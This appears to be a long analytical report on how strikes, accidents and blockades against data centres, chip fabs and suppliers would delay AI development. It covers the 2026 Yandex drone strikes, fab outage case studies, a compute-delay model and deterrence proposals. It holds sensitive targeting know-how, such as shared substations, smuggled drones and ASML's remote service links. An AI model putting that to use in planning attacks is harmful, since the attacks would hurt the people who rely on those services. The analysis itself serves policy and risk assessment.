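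Nobody has reported that these strikes delayed an AI model. The American military used Amazon's cloud to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but Fortune does not say that the work was done at the damaged sites, and a finished model can run anywhere that has suitable chips and a copy of the weights. According to Brookings, companies build this kind of site abroad because they can answer users' questions faster from nearby computers, while training can happen almost anywhere. Amazon's large training site for Anthropic is in Indiana.

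A strike on Stargate UAE, the data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, could do more harm to AI development. Iran has threatened to attack it. When OpenAI announced the project in May 2025, it expected the first 200 megawatts of a planned one gigawatt to open in 2026. A strike during construction would mainly mean losing money and future capacity. Once OpenAI relied on the site for research, it would also lose computing power already in use. No strike appears to have been reported, so the threat is evidence of Iran's intentions at most.

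### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecoms in mid-September 2026, according to an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War that NV reported in *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). The institute thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after battlefield setbacks.

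On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed the web-hosting company MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv. Only about one customer in 20 noticed any effect, because MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to take over (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, 2026). An attack on 25 September killed and injured people in Kyiv's Solomianskyi district (TechSpot, *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access*, 2026). The strikes cut 100,000 households off from the internet. Russia argued that Ukrainian military intelligence had used the site, and Ukrainian companies responded by moving data abroad (Morales, *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*, 2026).

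MiroHost lost its building, but 95 percent of its customers carried on. Copying a website to Poland is easy, and a company can rent ordinary servers there within minutes. Recovery would be harder for a laboratory that lost a training cluster, because it would need tens of thousands of scarce chips in one place and would struggle to reserve that many in advance without paying for a second cluster. There is no sign that the Ukrainian strikes affected the training of any AI model.

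### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, along with taxi, payment, delivery and cloud services, and trains its own language models. Ukrainian drones hit its data centre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, on the night of 7–8 October 2026, its Kaluga centre the next night, and its Vladimir centre on the night of 10–11 October. The Sasovo and Vladimir centres shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules. According to Mint, the strikes were reportedly retaliation for Russian attacks in Ukraine.

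The Sasovo site held tens of thousands of servers. On the first day, Yandex said it couldn't confirm whether it could restore them, according to Cyprus Mail. The failures spread to at least six countries, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Some people couldn't withdraw or transfer money through Yandex Pay, drivers and couriers couldn't cash out their earnings, and two Russian government systems for veterinary medicine and pesticides went into emergency mode.

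#### The supercomputers

The sites that shut down housed Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir. Together they can perform about 50 quadrillion calculations a second on the standard supercomputer test. Chervonenkis ranked 101st, Galushkin 134th and Lyapunov 161st in the June 2026 Top500 list of the world's fastest machines, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). Yandex installed them in 2020 and 2021 with Nvidia A100 chips, about 3,800 in total according to its published specifications.

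An A100 performs roughly a third as many calculations per second in AI training as the later H100, so the three machines are equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana site has the equivalent of 472,000, some 400 times as many. Yandex may also have newer chips that are not on the Top500 list, since owners choose whether to submit their machines.

Four specialists interviewed by the science news outlet T-invariant were all initially convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered badly, according to Meduza's translation of the article, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). Their main reason was that Yandex's data centres cool their servers with filtered outside air, which saves electricity but can also pull in smoke. Soot contains conductive carbon, so particles that settle on a circuit board can short-circuit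 neighbouring contacts. Other products of the fire can corrode the metal.

T-invariant estimated that cleaning the machines could take months, and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. It also said that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI computing as early as November. Liquid-cooled parts would have been better protected from soot, but Yandex had only started introducing them that summer. An industry source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that they expected deliveries of replacement equipment to take up to six months. That estimate covered equipment for the damaged data centres in general, much of which is easier to buy than AI chips. Sanctions make both harder for a Russian company to buy.

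On 26 October Yandex said that the three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to more secure places. They would again support Yandex's services and train its language models "once brought back online", according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex gave no date for this and appears not to have announced one by early December. No outsider has publicly confirmed the machines' condition.

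Yandex's account is the more direct evidence, because its staff had seen the machines, while the four specialists had reasoned from the building's design. Yandex had good reasons to play down the damage, since it wants to keep its customers and deny Ukraine a success, but it admitted to critical damage elsewhere in the same data centres. It also moved the machines, which suggests it thought most of them were worth keeping. Both accounts could be partly right if the servers had collected soot but still worked after cleaning.

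#### The delay to Yandex's models

Yandex was still setting the machines up elsewhere when it made its statement, so those from Sasovo had been out of use for at least 18 days and Galushkin for at least 15. If none had restarted by 2 December, the outage would have reached about eight weeks at Sasovo and seven at Vladimir. A training run that depended on them would have been delayed by about as long, assuming Yandex had copies of the run's checkpoints at another site. Yandex has not said whether it was training a model at the time or whether any release will be late.

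Yandex can also make up for lost computing by building on other companies' models. In 2025 it said it had trained YandexGPT 5 Pro, one of its main models, starting from the weights of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model. This approach requires far less of Yandex's own computing, so losing its supercomputers may delay it by much less than the length of the outage. The strikes probably set back some of Yandex's AI research, but T-invariant's fear of a delay of years looks too pessimistic if the machines really survived. The strikes did not affect the world frontier, because Yandex's models were well behind it.

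#### Recovering the cloud

Yandex published far better figures for its cloud business, which had about 64,000 customers.

| Date in 2026 | State of Yandex's services |
|---|---|
| 8–11 October | Two sites stop completely and one partly |
| 23 October | Key cloud services work again; 90.47 percent of customers' cloud data is accessible |
| 10 November | 97.16 percent is accessible; Yandex declares the other 2.84 percent lost |
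| 19 November | Normal service guarantees apply again |
| 30 November | 99.99 percent of data on Yandex Disk, the file-storage service, is accessible |

The figure for 23 October comes from Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ*, and those for 10 and 19 November come from Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). All of these figures are Yandex's own. The lost data was on badly damaged equipment, and the data's owners had no backups on the platform. Yandex says customers who used its backup tools lost nothing.

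Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that Yandex engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. Yandex restored its key services in about two weeks, without waiting for all of its new equipment. Buying that equipment may well take up to six months, as an industry source told Kommersant. Yandex had spare capacity, other data centres and government help in finding new sites. It also had agreements with three rival cloud companies to move affected customers' services to them.

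Ukraine soon attacked two other companies' data centres. On 14 October, a drone hit a Sberbank site in Balakovo that Mint describes as still under construction. Another hit a data centre belonging to the internet company VK near St Petersburg on the night of 17–18 October. VK said its services kept working normally. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that 2026 would be the first year drone strikes that destroy data centres became common.

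### Lost services and lost research

The known effects on AI are small compared with the effects on ordinary services.

| Attack | Main services lost | Known loss of AI training capacity | Delay to an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Banking, payments, delivery and business software | None reported | None reported |
| Kyiv data centres | Internet access and some websites | None reported | None reported |
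| Yandex | Cloud, payments, taxis, email and file storage | Three supercomputers for at least 15 to 18 days | Likely, but Yandex has published no figure |
| Sberbank and VK | Little or nothing, according to VK for its own site | None reported | None reported |

Service outages can still slow research later. A company that loses part of its computing power has to decide who gets the rest, and angry customers are usually more urgent than an experiment. Yandex gave priority to people's access to their money, then to its loan products and transaction histories. Its supercomputers both support services and train models, so researchers may not get their old share when the machines come back online. An American laboratory under the same pressure could instead put its training run first.

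Companies also have a reason to publish figures about services but not about research, because customers can see when a payment app stops but only staff know when a training run does. The lack of reported delays to AI is therefore weaker evidence that there were none at Yandex, which was training models, than at MiroHost, which was hosting websites.

### American and Chinese training sites

The largest American training clusters would be much harder to move than Yandex's three supercomputers, which need about three megawatts, an amount many ordinary data centres could supply. A cluster the size of Amazon's in Indiana needs hundreds of megawatts, and any other site with that much power is probably already full of someone else's chips. Yandex could move its machines to new sites, though it has not said when they will run again. A laboratory with a much larger cluster would more likely have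 to wait for the damaged site to be repaired, even if every chip survived.

The size of a large AI campus also offers some protection, because a drone that sets fire to one building may leave the others intact. An attacker would cause more disruption by hitting something that all the buildings share, such as the main substation, and the outage could then last until replacement transformers arrive. Newer sites also mostly cool their chips with liquid, so soot, which worried T-invariant's specialists, would probably be a smaller problem there, though broken pumps and pipes would be a bigger one.

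An American company could replace the chips more easily than a Russian one, because it can order directly from Nvidia or design its own. By Epoch AI's estimates, it could get tens of thousands in about half a year. Chinese laboratories are somewhere in between, so the same damage would probably delay them longer than American ones. American export controls limit their purchases, but they can buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Russian companies can try to buy from those makers too, once Chinese demand leaves chips available.

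Distance affects the chance of an attack more than any of this. Iran's drones flew across the water to the Gulf sites, and Ukraine's flew a few hundred kilometres to Yandex's. Neither kind could cross an ocean to reach Indiana. But an attacker can smuggle drones closer to the target, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it took drones into Russia in lorries and used them against air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. American data centres prepare mainly for intruders. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes data centres in general as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles.

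The attention to northern Virginia may be partly misplaced for frontier AI, because much of the newest training capacity is in other states. Suhas Subramanyam, the congressman who represents Ashburn, has warned that its dense cluster of data centres is becoming more of a target than Washington. An attack on the cluster could disrupt many online services. In *Data Center Warfare*, Kollars (2026) expects the new AI "megacampuses" to become high-value strategic targets and new data-centre hubs to change defence planning in the Indo-Pacific.

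A single attack with smuggled weapons would also be easier to recover from than the strikes of 2026, because repair crews could work without expecting another drone every night. Iran struck Amazon's sites for months, and Ukraine hit three Yandex sites in four days, before the company could recover from the first strike. An attacker would probably have to strike repeatedly, or destroy a large share of an American laboratory's chips, to delay the laboratory for more than a few months.

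## Attacks on chip factories and their suppliers

An attack on chip factories (fabs) would affect every laboratory that buys from them, and a laboratory that had lost a data centre could not order replacement chips. Nobody has attacked a leading-edge fab, so the evidence comes from fires, earthquakes, power cuts and contaminated chemicals. These have stopped fabs for between a few hours and about a month, and the slowest return to full production took just over three months. None of these accidents destroyed a fab that makes AI chips.

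### How an AI chip is made, and where

A chip starts as part of a blank silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. The fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and projects a pattern onto it. It then etches the pattern into the surface, adds or removes material, and repeats the cycle for the next layer. A leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the fab. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The Dutch company ASML makes all of them, and it sold only 44 in 2024.

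The largest AI processors use dies (single pieces of finished silicon) about as big as a lithography machine can print at once, so a wafer holds only about 60 of them. Nvidia's Blackwell processor joins two dies, which gives at most about 30 processors per wafer.

TSMC made 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2024, and most of its leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that almost all AI innovators were working with the company (*Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2024). Samsung and Intel are the only other chipmakers close to the leading edge.

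Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research put their shares in the second quarter of 2025 at 62 percent for SK Hynix, 21 percent for Micron and 17 percent for Samsung. Most of this memory comes from South Korea, but SK Hynix's newest generation sits on a base layer that TSMC makes. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. The first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Arizona fab, which Nvidia showed in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

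### Why a short stop costs weeks

A fab always has about three months of unfinished work on its production line. One that starts 100,000 wafers a month therefore has about 300,000 in process. If a half-second power dip ruins 5 percent of them, the fab loses 15,000 wafers, or four and a half days of production.

Wafers spoil because many steps can't stop halfway. A furnace may cool too soon, or a freshly etched surface may wait too long for its next coating. Fans constantly push filtered air through the clean room, and when they stop, dust settles on wafers and machines. A lithography machine needs recalibrating after it is shaken or restarted, because it has to line up each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres.

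NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, described such a restart at its two fabs in Austin, Texas, which lost power, gas and water in a winter storm in February 2021. In a planned shutdown, NXP takes about a week to idle a fab safely and another two to restart it. This time it had only a few hours to shut down. When the utilities came back in late February, staff first checked the safety systems and tested the air, then powered up nearly 1,000 machines in each fab and measured each one for particles a thousandth the width of a hair. Burst pipes had wrecked some of the air-handling units, so workers cut through the roof and lowered in new ones by crane. NXP was still checking the buildings' safety in mid-March.

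### What accidents have cost

| Accident | Outage | Output lost | Time to full production | Leading-edge chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware at TSMC, August 2018 | 2–3 days | Thousands of wafers, according to press reports | About 3 days | Yes, reportedly |
| Freeze at Samsung's Austin fab, February 2021 | About 4 weeks | About 71,000 wafers affected | 90 percent after 6 weeks | No |
| Fire at Renesas' Naka fab, March 2021 | 29 days | About a quarter of the wafers in process, plus lost production | 97 days | No |
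| Contamination at Kioxia's flash-memory fabs, January 2022 | About a month, partial | About 7 exabytes of Western Digital's supply | Normal operations after about a month; full output later | Advanced memory, but no AI processors |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Hours to 3 days | Undisclosed number of wafers; NT$3 billion | 3 days for the machines | Yes |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | Partial; length not published | Up to 20,000 wafers, according to press reports; NT$5.3 billion | Not published | Yes |
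| Gas failure at TSMC Arizona, September 2025 | A few hours | Thousands of wafers, according to unnamed sources | Not published | Yes |

The 2018 malware infection at TSMC is the closest case to a cyberattack. According to TSMC (2018), staff made a mistake while installing software for a new machine, and a virus spread when the machine was connected to the network. The virus was a variant of WannaCry, ransomware that had infected computers worldwide the year before, and it reached fabs in three cities (Caixin Global's *Taiwan Chipmaker Back Online After Outbreak of Suspected North Korean Virus* (2018)). International Business Times reported that it affected chips made with the 7-nanometre process, TSMC's most advanced at the time. TSMC said nobody had targeted it. The company expected to lose no more than 2 percent of the quarter's revenue and to deliver the delayed chips in the next quarter.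 General-purpose malware stopped some of the world's best fabs for two or three days. A state could design malware to damage machines or to spoil wafers unnoticed, which would probably take longer to fix.

A Samsung executive said the company had time to prepare its Austin fab because the power and water cuts were announced beforehand (ChannelNews, *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*). The fab still reached only 90 percent of normal production by 31 March, and the damage came to 300–400 billion won (Kim, 2021, *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown*). The effect on world supply was small because the shutdown affected only 1 to 2 percent of global contract-manufacturing capacity for 300-millimetre wafers (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung's S2 Fab Shutdown in Texas*).

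The Renesas fire caused the slowest recovery in the table, though it burned for less than six hours. It damaged 23 machines in one building in Japan, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021). The company expected 11 replacements by the end of April, but thought some of the others might not arrive until after June. Production restarted on 17 April and returned to its pre-fire level on 24 June, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021). Shipments did not recover until about the third week of July, because new wafers had to be processed first. Renesas mostly makes older kinds of chips, and it could make about two-thirds of the building's products elsewhere. A company that lost 23 machines of the newest kind would have fewer alternatives.

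A contaminated material affected two Kioxia sites at once. Western Digital (2022), which shares the fabs' output, said operations were back to normal in late February, but expected the shortage to last through two quarters as production built up again.

TSMC's leading-edge fabs recovered quickly from the earthquakes. After the April 2024 earthquake, more than 70 percent of the machines were working again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. TSMC reported no structural damage and no harm to its EUV machines, but a source told DIGITIMES that beams and columns had broken at a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan. TSMC later acknowledged in its annual report that the earthquakes had damaged buildings and equipment.

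The earthquake of January 2025 was weaker but closer to TSMC's fabs in southern Taiwan, and cost more. SemiMedia's *TSMC reports up to 20,000 wafers may be scrapped due to earthquake* (2025) gives the highest estimate of the wafers affected. TSMC can make over 16 million wafers a year, so 20,000 is about half a day's output, though a larger share of its leading-edge output if most of them came from the newest fabs. In February TSMC (2025) warned that the quarter's revenue would be near the bottom of its forecast of $25 billion to $25.8 billion. Revenue was $25.53 billion, slightly above the middle of that range (TSMC, 2025).

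The leading-edge fabs in the table recovered within days, as far as the companies have said, while the older ones took weeks or months. This doesn't show that newer fabs are tougher, because the older ones suffered fire, burst pipes and long power cuts, and none of the accidents is known to have broken an EUV machine.

### One supplier, many fabs

An attacker could also target the companies that supply fabs with gases, chemicals and machines. In September 2025 a power fault at the industrial gas company Linde cut off supplies to TSMC's Arizona fab. Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped* cites sources who said the fab stopped for at least a few hours and had to scrap thousands of wafers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona* reports that TSMC confirmed the power cut at its supplier but not the loss of wafers.

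The fab's customers include Apple, AMD and Nvidia. If 1,000 of the scrapped wafers carried Blackwell dies, Nvidia lost up to 30,000 processors. That would be enough for a sizeable training cluster, but Nvidia sells millions a year. Culpium's sources expected a negligible effect on customers.

In early 2019, a contaminated batch of photoresist, a chipmaking chemical, also forced TSMC to scrap a large number of wafers in Taiwan. TSMC made up the lost production in the next quarter, and Culpium puts the cost at about $25 million in operating profit for the year.

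Chipmakers lost a major source of neon when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, had made about half of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers of older lithography machines, and both stopped production. The price rose steeply, but chipmakers had stocks, recycled more of the gas and found other suppliers. No major fab is known to have closed for lack of neon.

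Specialised machine parts are probably harder to replace than gases, but ASML coped with the one recent disruption to their production. In January 2022 a fire at its Berlin factory damaged an area that made wafer clamps, which hold the wafer still inside an EUV machine. About two weeks later, ASML said it could manage without a significant effect on that year's output. A larger fire at ASML's main site, or at Zeiss, the German company that makes the machines' mirrors, could be far worse, because no other company makes EUV machines or their mirrors. Existing fabs would keep running at first, but they would have trouble getting spare parts, and new fabs would open late.

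### Losing a leading fab

Nobody has destroyed a fab that makes leading-edge AI chips. The closest comparable accident may be a fire that gutted a new United Integrated Circuits fab in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in October 1997. Neighbouring fabs kept running, so we can learn little from the fire about losing most of the industry at once.

States have attacked less advanced chip factories. In January 2025 the Russian chipmaker Kremniy El, which supplies the military, suspended production in Bryansk after a Ukrainian drone attack. Ukraine had already hit the plant in October 2024, but apparently didn't disable it permanently. The plant makes much simpler chips than TSMC and probably needs less specialised equipment to resume production.

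Estimates of how long it takes to build a fab differ partly because they count from different starting points. John VerWey of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2021 that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production, while those in Taiwan averaged 654. Most of these fabs were simpler than today's leading ones. Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years for a leading-edge fab includes planning.

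TSMC's first Arizona fab fits the longer estimate. TSMC announced it in May 2020 and began volume production around the end of 2024. A shortage of skilled staff to install equipment slowed the work, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took under two years to build and less than another year to start production, but it makes older kinds of chips. A government that treated rebuilding as an emergency could probably beat the Arizona schedule by waiving permits and paying for work around the clock.

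It would still need the machines and TSMC's engineers. At the 2024 rate of 44 a year, ASML would take over two years to replace 100 lost EUV machines, even if it sent none to other customers. The Arizona fab got its high yields with help from experienced staff and working fabs in Taiwan, which might not be available after a war.

Until new fabs opened, AI companies would have to compete for the remaining capacity. Fabs outside TSMC make about 10 percent of advanced dies, which might nearly meet the needs of the four largest AI chip designers, who used about 12 percent in 2025. But these designers tailor their chips to TSMC's process, and redesigning them for Samsung or Intel could take a year or longer. The AI share of demand has also been growing. In 2024 TSMC expected revenue from AI server chips to grow by about 50 percent a year for five years.

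Packaging plants are simpler than fabs and would probably be quicker to rebuild. But losing them would hurt sooner, because AI companies already use nearly all of the supply.

Huawei's experience suggests how long it can take to recover from losing TSMC. New American rules cut it off in September 2020. It relied partly on stockpiled chips until August 2023, when it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. The recovery took three years, and the new chip used a process similar to the one TSMC introduced in 2018. SMIC had working fabs throughout and could still buy many foreign machines. A country whose chipmakers had lost their fabs would start from a worse position, though American companies would have better access to suppliers than Huawei did.

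### A blockade of Taiwan, or a war

A blockade could stop TSMC without damaging any of its machines. Finished chips are light enough to leave by air, but Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel by sea, and gas generates nearly half of its electricity. In war games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in 2025, Taiwan's gas ran out after about ten days of a blockade, its coal after seven weeks and its oil after 20 weeks. Taiwan could give the fabs priority for the remaining power, but they would also need imported chemicals and spare parts.

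The published estimates of the cost are mostly in dollars rather than chips:

- Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Most of this was the revenue of companies that couldn't get Taiwanese chips. The figure leaves out sanctions and any military response.
- Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a year-long blockade would reduce world output by about 5 percent, and a war by about 10 percent, or $10 trillion. The war scenario assumes that Taiwan's chip production stops and that trade between China and Western countries breaks down.
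- Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that a one-year halt at Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost electronics companies $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, replacing the capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. This assumes that the rest of the world keeps working normally.

The three-year figure is the most useful for AI, but it is a minimum and covers both old and new chips. It also predates the boom in AI chips, so the cost today would probably be higher.

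The supply of AI chips would fall much faster than total output. Epoch AI's lead times imply that chips already past the packaging stage could keep reaching customers for about eight weeks. After that, American laboratories would depend on wafers made in Arizona, which would be of little use unless they could be packaged elsewhere. A laboratory could therefore go from normal deliveries to almost none in about two months. A blockade that ended after a month would be much less serious if the fabs had shut down in an orderly way. If they had suddenly lost power, TSMC would have to carry out the kind of restart NXP described at many fabs at once.

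This dependence will shrink if TSMC carries out its plans to expand abroad. TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will eventually be in Arizona, and DIGITIMES reported in January 2026 that the company might build up to 12 plants there. The United States would then keep a substantial supply if production in Taiwan stopped, provided that Arizona also had enough packaging capacity.

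The loss of TSMC would do less direct harm to China, because export controls already keep its laboratories from buying most of the best chips. China would lose smuggled chips, and a war could cut off its imports of chipmaking equipment. A blockade would probably still hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, at least at first.

#### Switching off the machines

China would also gain little by capturing the fabs if their machines no longer worked. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC. ASML had assured Dutch officials of this when they discussed the risk of an invasion. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. Nobody has shown publicly how the shutdown would work, or how long a skilled engineer would need to reverse it.

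EUV machines need frequent servicing, updates and spare parts from ASML and would gradually stop working without them, so a permanent shutdown might not be necessary. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

An attacker who gained control of ASML's service connection might be able to stop fabs in several countries at once. If the attacker only locked the machines, ASML could presumably unlock them within days or weeks, but if the attacker could make them damage themselves, customers might have to wait for parts that only ASML supplies. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried either.

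### From a lost wafer to a later model

A fab shutdown takes many months to affect finished models. Epoch AI estimates that chips ship about four months after their wafer leaves the fab. If installation then takes six weeks, training three months, and post-training and testing another six weeks (all assumed figures), destroying a wafer that was about to leave the fab would first affect a model due about ten months after the attack. For a wafer that had just entered the fab, the effect would come after about 13 months. Models due earlier would go ahead mostly as planned, though laboratories would have fewer new chips for experiments and customers after four or five months.

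Stocks of chips lengthen this grace period only if the chips are finished and stored away from the fab, so the useful stock is smaller than the inventory in company accounts. TSMC held about 90 days of inventory in early 2024, but much of a manufacturer's inventory is unfinished wafers, which an attack would destroy along with the fab.

Chips already in data centres provide a much larger cushion. If a laboratory's stock of chips doubles over a year through steady deliveries, a three-day stop at the fab would cut the year's new chips by less than 1 percent and the year-end stock by about 0.4 percent. If the stock kept doubling each year, the laboratory would catch up in about two days. These figures overstate the loss, because TSMC usually makes up the missing wafers within a quarter or two.

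If production instead stopped for the whole year, the laboratory would end the year with half the chips it had expected, and it would fall further behind each month until production resumed. Some of its old chips would also fail, with no replacements. It could still train models on its working chips and find more efficient methods, so its progress would slow rather than stop.

### "Slowing Moore's Law"

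Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American writer, argued in his 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could slow progress in computing by controlling or destroying chip factories. Moore's Law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Branwen was mainly interested in whether slower hardware would delay computer emulations of human brains, which need enormous processing power. Such a delay might make researchers more likely to build artificial general intelligence some other way first.

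The argument is that progress in hardware affects which kinds of AI people can build, and that a small number of very expensive factories make the hardware. Those factories are vulnerable to states, but terrorists would struggle to get past ordinary security. A state or a group of states could therefore slow hardware progress by regulating the factories or attacking them. Branwen expected attacks in one region to delay progress by years rather than decades, because the industry would rebuild elsewhere.

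He supported the claim of fragility with accidents:

- In 1993 a fire at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan wiped out the source of 60 percent of the world's supply of a resin used in chip packaging. Memory prices rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks.
- In 2010 a power dip of 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba flash-memory fab took two days to recover from, and reportedly cut the fab's production for the quarter by 20 percent.
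- In 2011 floods in Thailand hit the centre of about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. The storage company Backblaze paid more per gigabyte for the next two years than it had just before the floods.

The later accidents support part of his case, since they show that small causes can produce large losses. A contaminated material disrupted two of Kioxia's sites for about a month, and Renesas took 97 days to recover from a fire in one building. But the losses were in output, and there is little sign that they slowed the development of better chips. TSMC started making 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, as it had planned before either of the recent earthquakes. Even the resin shortage had a limited direct effect. The industry found plenty of substitutes within a week, and although memory stayed scarce until the end of 1995, an industry analyst whom Branwen quotes blamed other factors.

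The floods are his best evidence of a lasting effect, because hard-drive prices never returned to their old rate of decline. He concluded that the floods had set the trend back by about two years. But the industry was also merging into three companies, which reduced competition, and buyers were turning from desktop computers to tablets, so some of the slowdown would probably have happened anyway.

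None of this refutes his main argument, which is about states deliberately destroying fabs. Every company in the table kept most of its machines, staff and suppliers, and other fabs could cover some of the losses. The industry has also become more concentrated since he wrote. Five companies could make the most advanced chips of 2012, compared with three today, and TSMC dominates production.

Branwen was much less convincing about whether states would act. He predicted with "~100% confidence" that nobody would ever use conventional military force against fabs to delay artificial general intelligence. He reasoned that the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, even though that threat was clearer. But Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, so some states do attack a rival's technology before it is ready. The strikes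 on Kremniy El show that a government at war will treat a chip factory as a military target, but they don't count against his prediction, because Ukraine was trying to reduce Russia's supply of weapons.

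## How lost computing power becomes lost time

Losing a data centre reduces a laboratory's compute immediately, while losing a fab reduces it later. The length of the delay depends mainly on how fast the country's compute was growing, because a stock that doubles every year soon makes up for even a large loss.

### A simple model

Suppose a country's installed compute doubles every T years, so a stock of 1 today grows to 2^(t/T) after t years. If a strike today destroys a fraction f of the stock and new chips keep arriving on the original schedule, the country stays short by f, and its stock after t years is 2^(t/T) − f.

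Now take a milestone that needs as much compute as the country expected to have after m years, which is 2^(m/T). The country reaches it s years late, when

2^((m + s)/T) − f = 2^(m/T)

Adding f to both sides, dividing by 2^(m/T) and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the delay:

s = T × log2(1 + f × 2^(−m/T))

If T is one year and the strike destroys 90 percent of the stock, a milestone that was due immediately slips by about 0.93 years. One due in one year slips by 0.54 years, and one due in two years by 0.29. Later milestones slip less because the lost chips are a smaller share of the compute they need. Even a strike that destroyed the whole stock could not cause a delay longer than T, because planned deliveries would replace all the lost chips in that time.

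If a halt in production stops new chips from arriving for L years and growth then resumes where it stopped, every later milestone slips by L years, however far away it is. If the strike also destroys a fraction f of the installed chips, the delay from that loss adds to L.

The delay therefore depends heavily on the level at which production resumes. Suppose T is one year, production stops for a year, and the factories then go straight to the output they had planned for that date. The country loses only the chips the factories would have made during the halt, and a milestone due three years after the halt began slips by two months instead of twelve. Factories that were only cut off, for instance by a short blockade, might catch up like this, but factories that had to be rebuilt probably couldn't.

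Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, based on spending of roughly $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. That growth rate gives a doubling time, T, of about 0.88 years, or ten and a half months. The estimate covers only one company over one year. It is also based on spending, and newer chips do more work per dollar, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

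Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. On the current trend, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI thinks 2035 is more likely. Growing from OpenAI's $15 billion to a trillion in ten years means doubling about every 1.65 years.

| Milestone due | Half destroyed, T = 0.88 | 90 percent destroyed, T = 0.88 | 90 percent destroyed, T = 1.65 |
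|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 6 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| In one year | 3 months | 5 months | 13 months |
| In two years | 1.5 months | 2.6 months | 9 months |

If compute growth slows as Epoch AI expects, the same strike causes more than three times as much delay at the two-year mark. A country that is doubling its compute every ten months can recover from losses that would seriously delay a country whose building programme is limited by electricity or money.

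### The 2026 strike model

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, which Felix Choussat published on the discussion site LessWrong in 2026. Choussat now researches the geopolitics of AI at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is the lead author of the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Choussat did the work before joining the centre and doesn't speak for it, and his results pose problems for the proposal.

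The model has four steps:

1. It sets a target in effective compute for each milestone. The milestones, an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers and then superintelligence, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
2. It projects how much compute the United States and China will have. The growth rate comes from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and the way compute is spread across sites comes mostly from Epoch AI's data. Choussat starts China at about 14 percent of the world's compute and lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off smuggling, legal imports and remote access.
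3. It uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to estimate how compute turns into better algorithms.
4. It removes the destroyed compute and compares the new date of each milestone with the original one.

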